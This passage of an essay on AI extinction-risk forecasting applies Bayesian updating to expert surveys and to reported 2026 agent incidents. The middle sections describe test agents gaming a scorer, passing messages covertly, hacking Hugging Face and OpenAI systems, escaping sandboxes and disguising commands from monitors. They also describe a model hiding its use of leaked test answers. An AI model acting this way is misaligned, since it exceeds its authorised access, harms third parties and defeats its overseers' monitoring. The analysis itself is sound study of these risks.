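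Mazur also found that true warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions, while false ones came more often from government officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage did not indicate whether a warning was true. When a feature is more common among true warnings than false ones, an analyst can use a likelihood ratio to adjust the starting estimate.

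Acting on a false alarm may still have been a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and its arrival fitted three theories about when epidemics recur. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare neurological disease was more common among the vaccinated.

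Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But two studies had suggested before the programme began that the virus was mild, and one adviser had proposed storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Whether a decision was alarmist depends on how people treated such evidence, so the absence of an epidemic the following winter does not settle the question.

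Late responses have also done harm. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

All these studies concern injuries and illness, so Mazur's finding that 58% of warnings were valid does not mean AI has a 58% chance of causing extinction. But the studies do weaken the argument for dismissing a warning because earlier ones were false. Moschella himself suggests climate change as a better comparison for AI than pandemics or nuclear war, because its dangers build gradually and leave time to respond. Global warming is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk.

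### Panics that ended without an answer

Worries about new media seem to be the clearest case of fears that did not come true. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how they recur. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media.

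Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. First, the public starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they can answer those questions, a newer technology appears and people forget the old one.

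On this account, the worry about radio ended because television arrived, and evidence had little to do with it. The fact that a panic faded therefore doesn't show it was a false alarm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) suggests another reason such worries fade: people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Familiarity could have that effect even if the technology were harmful.

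Orben expects that someone will sooner or later invent a harmful technology, and fears that research will be too slow to guide the response. She has since extended that concern to AI. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in *Science* that research on the harms of digital technology moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

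### How promises have turned out

We can also check past hopes for a technology against what happened. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Instead, Hansen and Tickner report, the cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s alone. US utilities had already postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by late 1975, when borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. That was more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so public fear after the accident can't explain these postponements, though many people blame public fear for the industry's decline in the United States.

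The promised benefits of electricity did arrive, but they took decades. At first, factory owners who installed electric motors gained little. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the large gains came only when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. This also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained.

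Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth in the United States did not pick up until the mid-1990s, more than 40 years after the first commercial computers.

Whether history supports the hope that AI will add two years to British life expectancy by 2050 depends on the starting date we use to measure these delays. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a 40-year delay would put AI's main benefits in 2062, which is too late. But if we measure the delay for computers from the first personal computers in the mid-1970s, it is about 20 years, and a similar delay would put AI's benefits in the early 2040s.

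A technology that does well in testing can also fall short in practice, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the infection.

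The list of 24 technologies cannot show how often a technology expected to transform the economy does so, because Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar selected technologies for their transformative effects. All 24 transformed the economy, so Laplace's rule would give the next one a 25/26, or 96%, chance of doing the same, but this reasoning is circular. A fair reference class would contain every technology that well-informed people once expected to transform the economy, including nuclear power and the passenger airship. Optimists who cite electricity and pessimists who cite nuclear weapons have both chosen their example after learning how it turned out.

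### Is AI a tool or a new kind of agent?

Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these past cases it resembles. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that it will change society over decades.

They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and society slowly reorganises around them. A breakthrough in the first stage does not remove the delays in the others. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes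 on real roads are dangerous.

Surveys can also make the spread of AI look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images on request. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figure has probably risen since, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most organisations still used decades-old statistical methods for tasks with serious consequences, such as predicting who will commit a crime.

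If all this continues, people will have time to notice and correct failures, as they did with earlier technologies, and the 24 safe cases will be relevant to AI. The two authors expect supervising AI systems to make up a growing share of human work.

They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still think there is a 5% or 10% chance of disaster. Their argument also depends on the claim that AI's risks come mainly from its use across society. A weapon can do harm without spreading through the economy. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would give little protection against a system used by a single army, or one that caused damage while its developers were still testing it.

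The opposing view is that AI may become an agent that pursues goals and makes its own plans. None of the 24 technologies could do this. A steam engine can explode, but it can't foresee being shut down and act to prevent it. If future AI systems could, a long record of safe tools would be weak evidence that they are safe.

*How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) summarises a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous. In it, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip factory tells the system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so.

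Garfinkel thought the problem deserved more work but doubted several parts of this story. He saw little reason to expect such a sudden jump by one system. The order of events also seemed wrong to him, because researchers usually specify the goal or feedback first and the system becomes capable through training. Machines could already learn things that nobody can define exactly, such as how to recognise a face, so he asked why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

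Language models have since weakened one of these doubts and strengthened another. Users now routinely give new goals to systems that are already capable, as in the story. But these systems usually interpret instructions far more sensibly than the paperclip machine does. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can understand what people want without reliably acting on it.

People who see AI as an agent also need a reference class, and a good one is hard to find. They could look at what happened when a more capable species met less capable ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. Yet dogs and wheat have flourished alongside us, at least in numbers, and people design AI and can test it before release, which Neanderthals could not do with *Homo sapiens*. They could also look at powerful human agents who are supposed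 to serve others. Armies sometimes overthrow the governments that pay them, but no army has wiped out humanity. There is no agreed list of such cases, so any probability drawn from them depends more on judgement than on counting.

### Combining the classes

A forecaster doesn't have to choose a single class. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will behave like earlier technologies and gives it a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if it does. They put the remaining 10% on AI being a new kind of agent, and in that case they give extinction a 20% chance. Their estimate is

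0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

Nearly all of this estimate comes from the possibility they consider unlikely. If they reduced its probability from 10% to 1%, the estimate would fall to 0.3%, and if they raised it to 50%, the estimate would rise to 10%. The 20% matters just as much, and no historical count supports it. Two people can therefore agree about every technology on the list and still start with very different estimates.

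For the extinction question, 2% is a reasonable starting point to illustrate the method. It matches Jeffreys' figure and is close to the 2.5% from listing the routes to disaster. A range of 0.1% to 4% covers both a sceptic who relies mainly on the record of ordinary technologies and someone who accepts Laplace's rule. Someone who already thinks AI is probably a new kind of agent would start higher. In odds, the starting point is about 0.02 and the range is 0.001 to 0.04.

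## Adjusting the estimate for evidence about AI

The history of technology suggested 2% as a starting estimate for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. How far new evidence should move that figure depends on how much more probable the evidence would be if extinction were coming than if it were not. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century English minister Thomas Bayes, turns this into arithmetic:

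new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a new safety test on leading AI systems has a 30% chance of an alarming result if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 10% chance if it isn't. An alarming result then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the estimated probability of extinction was 2% before the test, the odds were 0.0204. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.0612, and dividing that by 1.0612 gives a new probability of 5.8%.

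The same test result would move someone who began at 20% from odds of 0.25 to odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. The two people would then be 37 percentage points apart instead of 18, although both responded correctly to the result. A widening gap between two estimates therefore doesn't prove that either person is ignoring the evidence.

Large changes of mind need strong evidence. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, slightly less than five independent results with a ratio of 3 each would provide combined. A person who makes that move after reading one worrying article has either overreacted or never believed the 0.12%.

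### Why nobody should expect to become more worried

The safety test could also produce a reassuring result. This has a 70% chance if AI is going to cause extinction and a 90% chance otherwise, so its ratio is 0.78, and it would lower the estimate from 2% to about 1.6%. Someone at 2% should expect an alarming result about 10% of the time. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, is

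0.104 × 5.77% + 0.896 × 1.56% = 2%.

People can expect new evidence about AI to change how worried they are, but not to make them more or less worried on average. If they knew that next month's evidence would on average make them more worried, they would already have a reason to be more worried today.

People can easily break this rule without noticing. Someone may treat a company's decision to pause training as proof that AI is out of control, and a decision to continue as proof that the company is reckless. At least one of those reactions must be wrong. An optimist makes the same mistake by crediting AI with every rise in productivity and blaming every flat year on slow adoption.

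The rule also explains why worry tends to build up. Alarming events are rare and raise an estimate a lot, so people notice them. Each quiet month between them should lower the estimate a little, but hardly anyone revises an estimate when nothing happens.

### Ten reports of one event

Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 2% to 99.9%. Ten newspaper reports about one such result should raise it only to 5.8%. Once they know about the result, the other nine reports are about equally likely whether or not AI is going to cause extinction. Those reports can still help confirm the result or correct its details.

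The most widely reported AI incident of 2026 led to hundreds of news stories and several longer reports, but together they are evidence of only one incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and published two longer accounts on 26 August. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI's accounts drew on that investigation, which relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

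Later disclosures are harder to count. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first incidents reported under a new disclosure framework. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz). OpenAI disputes the accusations.

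These lists may overlap, and they come from one company that had started searching its records, so a larger number of reports may partly reflect more reporting rather than more incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a case at another company, Anthropic, which is closer to independent evidence. A model there came across the answers to a test it was taking, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed the model working out how to hide what it had done.

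Some reports warrant a ratio close to 1. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary passed on an unnamed contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The evidence pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. Such faults would be about as common whether or not AI was dangerous.

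### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by giving agents a set of problems called ExploitGym. Each problem required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in separate "sandboxes", or isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models.

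Agents stuck on such problems found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden codes without solving the problems. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, so they looked for ways to fool it.

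About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside the task. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check. Other agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

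### How much the incident should change the estimate

The incident tells us more about whether people can control advanced AI than about extinction, so we need to split the estimate. Call AI *manageable* if companies will keep it within limits using the methods and care that we can realistically expect of them, and *hard to control* if they won't. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI being hard to control. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 9% in that case and at 0.25% if AI is manageable, mostly from misuse. Their overall estimate is

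0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 2%.

They now have to ask how probable such an incident was by the end of 2026 on each view. A useful description of the incident is that many agents from a leading laboratory break out of their test environment and attack another organisation, although nobody told them to. "An AI does something alarming" is too broad, because it was almost certain on both views, and including the exact number of messages is too specific, because that number was extremely unlikely on both.

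The case for a high ratio rests on what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in, so this was not one faulty agent. OpenAI had closed an earlier route and rebuilt the software store a few days before, but the agents found another way through. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who considers the incident a real loss of control and warns that the next one could happen in financial markets. Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the agents did what safety researchers had long predicted by pursuing success at a task in ways nobody intended.

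The case for a low ratio rests on what OpenAI did. Klonick's July article, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), argues that the evidence shows an ordinary firm cutting corners, and that describing the models as unstoppable advertised them. Reports in August gave her more support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the failures. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff responding to an alert on 27 June found agents using the software store as a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. The company detected the later activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have caught it.

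Klonick's reading is only partly reassuring, because if leading companies cut corners, AI that careful people could control may still be hard to control in practice. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its failure was as much one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as of security. Wijk and colleagues can't settle how much each contributed, because they spent six days on site and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

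Deception would be stronger evidence than hacking, because control depends on people being able to see what AI systems do. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, but the disguised commands were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

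Suppose our forecaster decides that such an incident had a 60% chance if AI is hard to control and 30% if it is manageable. The ratio is 2. The odds that AI is hard to control go from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. The estimate for extinction becomes

0.333 × 9% + 0.667 × 0.25% ≈ 3.2%.

The odds of extinction have gone up by a factor of only 1.6, because AI could be hard to control without causing extinction. Most of the argument over the incident is about how likely it would be if AI is manageable. Someone who agrees with Klonick might say 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and an estimate of 2.3%. Someone who thinks manageable AI would hardly ever do this, and says 10%, gets a ratio of 6 and an estimate of 5.5%.

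Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) suggests that two parts of the story should reduce worry. A supposedly inferior Chinese system seems to have defended Hugging Face well enough, and nobody appeared to have been harmed. The post's complaint that few people gave these any weight is fair. But an early incident would probably do limited damage on either view, so its mildness has a likelihood ratio only a little below 1. According to California's lawsuit, Hugging Face's security team also spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, so the harm was larger than it first seemed.

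Alexander raises another objection, that the incident was no surprise, because AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. Someone who was nearly certain it would happen, whether or not AI is hard to control, should not change their estimate. Someone who expected it because they already thought AI was hard to control has little left to learn from it, but a sceptic who thought it unlikely still has to update.

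### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI then paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

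When pieces of evidence are connected, the ratio for each piece has to take the earlier pieces as given. Here, that means comparing how probable these events were on each view *once the July incident had happened*. Nearly any company would have paused something after such a public failure, so the August pause has a ratio close to 1.

The September events provide two pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. The first is that new problems appeared despite two months of extra effort. The chance of that might be 75% if AI is hard to control and 50% if it is manageable, a ratio of 1.5. The second is that OpenAI then stopped work and gave up a planned product. Such restraint is more likely if AI is manageable. Its chance might be 50% if AI is hard to control and 75% if it is manageable, a ratio of 0.67. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the estimate stays at 3.2%. Counting only the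 new problems or only the restraint would change the estimate without good reason.

These percentages are debatable. Cancelling a release costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* shows that the second pause lasted only 11 days. During it, OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, and they escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. The company fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors seeing them. However, METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its public products, but they had not verified this.

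OpenAI's reason for shelving the model may be the most informative detail. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted a model that did not give up when a task became difficult, but persistence also made the model more likely to act without permission. Persistence had also contributed to the July incident. If the quality that makes agents useful also makes them harder to control, companies will keep facing this trade-off.

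### Do faster programmers mean a richer economy?

The same method applies to evidence of benefits. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2035 AI will have raised output per hour of work across the US economy at least 10% above what it would otherwise have been.

The effect of AI is easiest to see in software. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

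The two studies agree about activity. The doubling of pull requests mostly repeats what the larger figure already shows, so we should count them once. A jump in activity this large might have a 90% chance if large gains are coming and 60% if they aren't, a ratio of 1.5. The small rise in releases is new information. Given the jump in activity, a rise that small might have a 30% chance if large gains are coming and 60% if they aren't, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.75, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%. The first study alone would have raised it to 39%.

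The gap between activity and releases has several possible explanations. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. Each release may now contain more improvements, so counting releases would understate the gain. Or companies may not yet have reorganised around the new tools, as factory owners once had to do for electric motors. If so, much larger gains could come later.

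Even the higher figure implies only a small gain for the whole economy. If 2% of all work goes into writing software, doing that work 2.09 times as fast would free about 1% of the country's labour. A 30% speedup, matching the rise in releases, would free about 0.5%. Gains of 10% would require similar improvements in many other occupations, or software that speeds up discoveries elsewhere. Neither study measured those effects, so both are weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

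### How the forecasts have fared

Another kind of evidence is how well each outlook predicted the last few years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast from the alarmed side. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings the systems kill nearly everyone. When the group graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026, it found that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

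If that pace continued, a development that the scenario predicted two years after its start would happen after about three. The forecast would then be wrong about the date but closer than many people expected. But the group graded its own work, and descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. The same caution applies to Alexander's claim that the Hugging Face incident fits the scenario's account of how AI systems acquire goals, because he helped write the scenario.

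More moderate forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The gap between activity and releases fits the sceptics' prediction that useful products would arrive more slowly than impressive demonstrations. Each outlook has therefore had some success, on different questions.

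None of these results is a direct test of whether AI will cause extinction, because they are mostly about speed.

### Faster progress and greater danger

Faster progress makes some dangers more likely. AI can't take control from people unless it can outwit them, and the earlier it can, the less time there will be to prepare. But capability is only one of the conditions for a disaster. Carlsmith, for example, estimated a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070. Raising that to 100% and leaving his other figures alone would increase his estimate of the risk only from about 5% to about 8%.

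The same ability can also help defenders. While testing its own systems, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Its developers have since released corrected versions. A more capable model would find more such flaws, and whether that made the world safer would depend on who found them first and how quickly people installed the fixes.

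Evidence about what a system does with its abilities is more useful. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, released in September, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This is evidence of greater danger because it concerns how often the model acted without permission, which a record score on a mathematics test would not show. If newer models scored higher on such tests but exceeded their authority less often, capability would be rising while danger fell.

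### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

All the ratios for 2026 were chosen after the event, when it's easy to pick numbers that justify what you already feel. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would count as evidence, how likely it is on each view, and a deadline.

METR and Alexander have suggested what to look for. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask after an incident, among other things, whether agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would deal with the cause. Alexander asks whether an agent would resist being switched off if shutdown would lower its score.

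The table applies this to our forecaster, who now sees a 33% chance that AI is hard to control and a 3.2% chance of extinction by 2100. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if AI is hard to control | Chance if AI is manageable | Extinction estimate if it happens | Extinction estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators confirm that agents hid serious misconduct from human monitors for over a month | 30% | 10% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
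| Agents in a public product, with its normal safeguards on, attack another organisation unprompted | 50% | 20% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Independent tests show that new training methods have eliminated the behaviour behind the July incident | 20% | 50% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| An AI system sets a record on a difficult mathematics test | 95% | 95% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a forecaster who would raise the estimate to 5.5% after a confirmed case of hidden misconduct has to lower it to 2.7% if the deadline passes without one. If a single incident satisfies the first two rows, the forecaster should work out one ratio for the whole incident instead of multiplying the two rows' ratios.

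Forecasts by prominent people often need rewriting before they can go in such a table. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents *could be capable* of taking over the internet. If nobody has seen such a takeover by September 2027, he may still have been right about what was possible. A usable version would name a simulated network and state how much of it the agents would have to capture.

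The forecaster's starting assumptions also limit how far these observations can move the extinction estimate. Even proof that AI is hard to control would raise it only to 9%, and proof that AI is manageable would lower it only to 0.25%. Moving it further would take other evidence, such as how well people recover after losing control of a system, or how easily someone could use a manageable system to make a weapon.

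Predictions of AI's benefits also need dates by which they can be checked. Our forecaster gives a 24% chance to large economic gains by 2035. They might decide that US output per hour has a 40% chance of growing by more than 3% a year over 2027 and 2028 if those gains are coming, and a 15% chance otherwise. Growth that fast would raise their estimate to 46%, and slower growth would lower it to 18%. An optimist who thinks slow growth would mean little, because electricity took decades to show its effects, should give fast growth perhaps a 20% chance even if large gains are coming. Slow growth would then lower the 24% estimate only to 23%, but fast growth would raise it only to 30%.

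## What to make of disagreement among experts

Our forecaster reached 3.2% without asking anyone else. People who have studied the risk for years give answers at almost every point on the scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists with expertise in AI whose estimates are at opposite extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

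### How far apart the estimates are

Newspapers most often quote figures from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people by email who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few very high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%.

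Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines all reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question had no deadline, and it also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had only risen to 18.3%. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers and only 51% gave 10% or more across three versions of the question. If a few more in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median could have stayed there. The quartiles, which the commentator Hanania gives in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, are more informative. A quarter of the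 researchers put the probability at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more.

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of a narrower event with a deadline, human extinction from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups differed most over AI.

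Other surveys count much smaller harms as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

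| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
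| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts and scores them later. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Such a disaster could leave about seven billion people alive, so the answers should not be averaged with estimates of extinction. Bloomberg considered these polls the best attempt it knew of to answer the question. It concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

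Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could agree with all three, because they differ in time frame and assumptions.

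### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the AI Impacts surveys. In June and July 2024, the team asked AI researchers which one thing about AI most worried them. Of the thousands who replied, only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. The team concluded that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

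But people's main worry is often not the worst thing they think could happen. An American driver has a roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, but may still say their main worry about driving is the cost of insurance. Likewise, a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, regard a flood of misinformation as almost certain, and name misinformation as their main worry. Since the question allowed only one main worry, a danger that every researcher ranked second would have scored 0%.

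AI Impacts found both attitudes in a single sample. In its December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same researchers' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put another 4% under "alignment and control" and 1% under "disempowerment", and some of those researchers probably had similar dangers in mind. Even if we add them all, most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI.

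O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, because it treats them as if they had special access to the future. One result from AI Impacts' own survey supports this objection. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Even AI experts' answers evidently depend on how a question is worded. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its method seem less robust than it is.

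Both surveys also had low response rates, about 8% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 10% for AI Impacts. If none of AI Impacts' nonrespondents would have given 10% or more, then only about 5% of all invited researchers would, compared with 51% of those who responded. Nothing suggests that nonrespondents are so unworried, but the survey can't rule it out.

In December 2024, 34% of the AI researchers surveyed preferred a slower global pace of development, and the same share preferred a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The incidents of 2026 may have changed minds, but differences in the wording or the sample could also explain much of the increase.

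### Whose record helps

A natural way to choose between experts is to check who has been right before. Of the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, four concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

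We can treat these results as evidence about which group understood AI progress better. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four results came about largely because AI models improved faster than expected, so a fair ratio is closer to that for a single question, perhaps 3 or 4.

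The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate.

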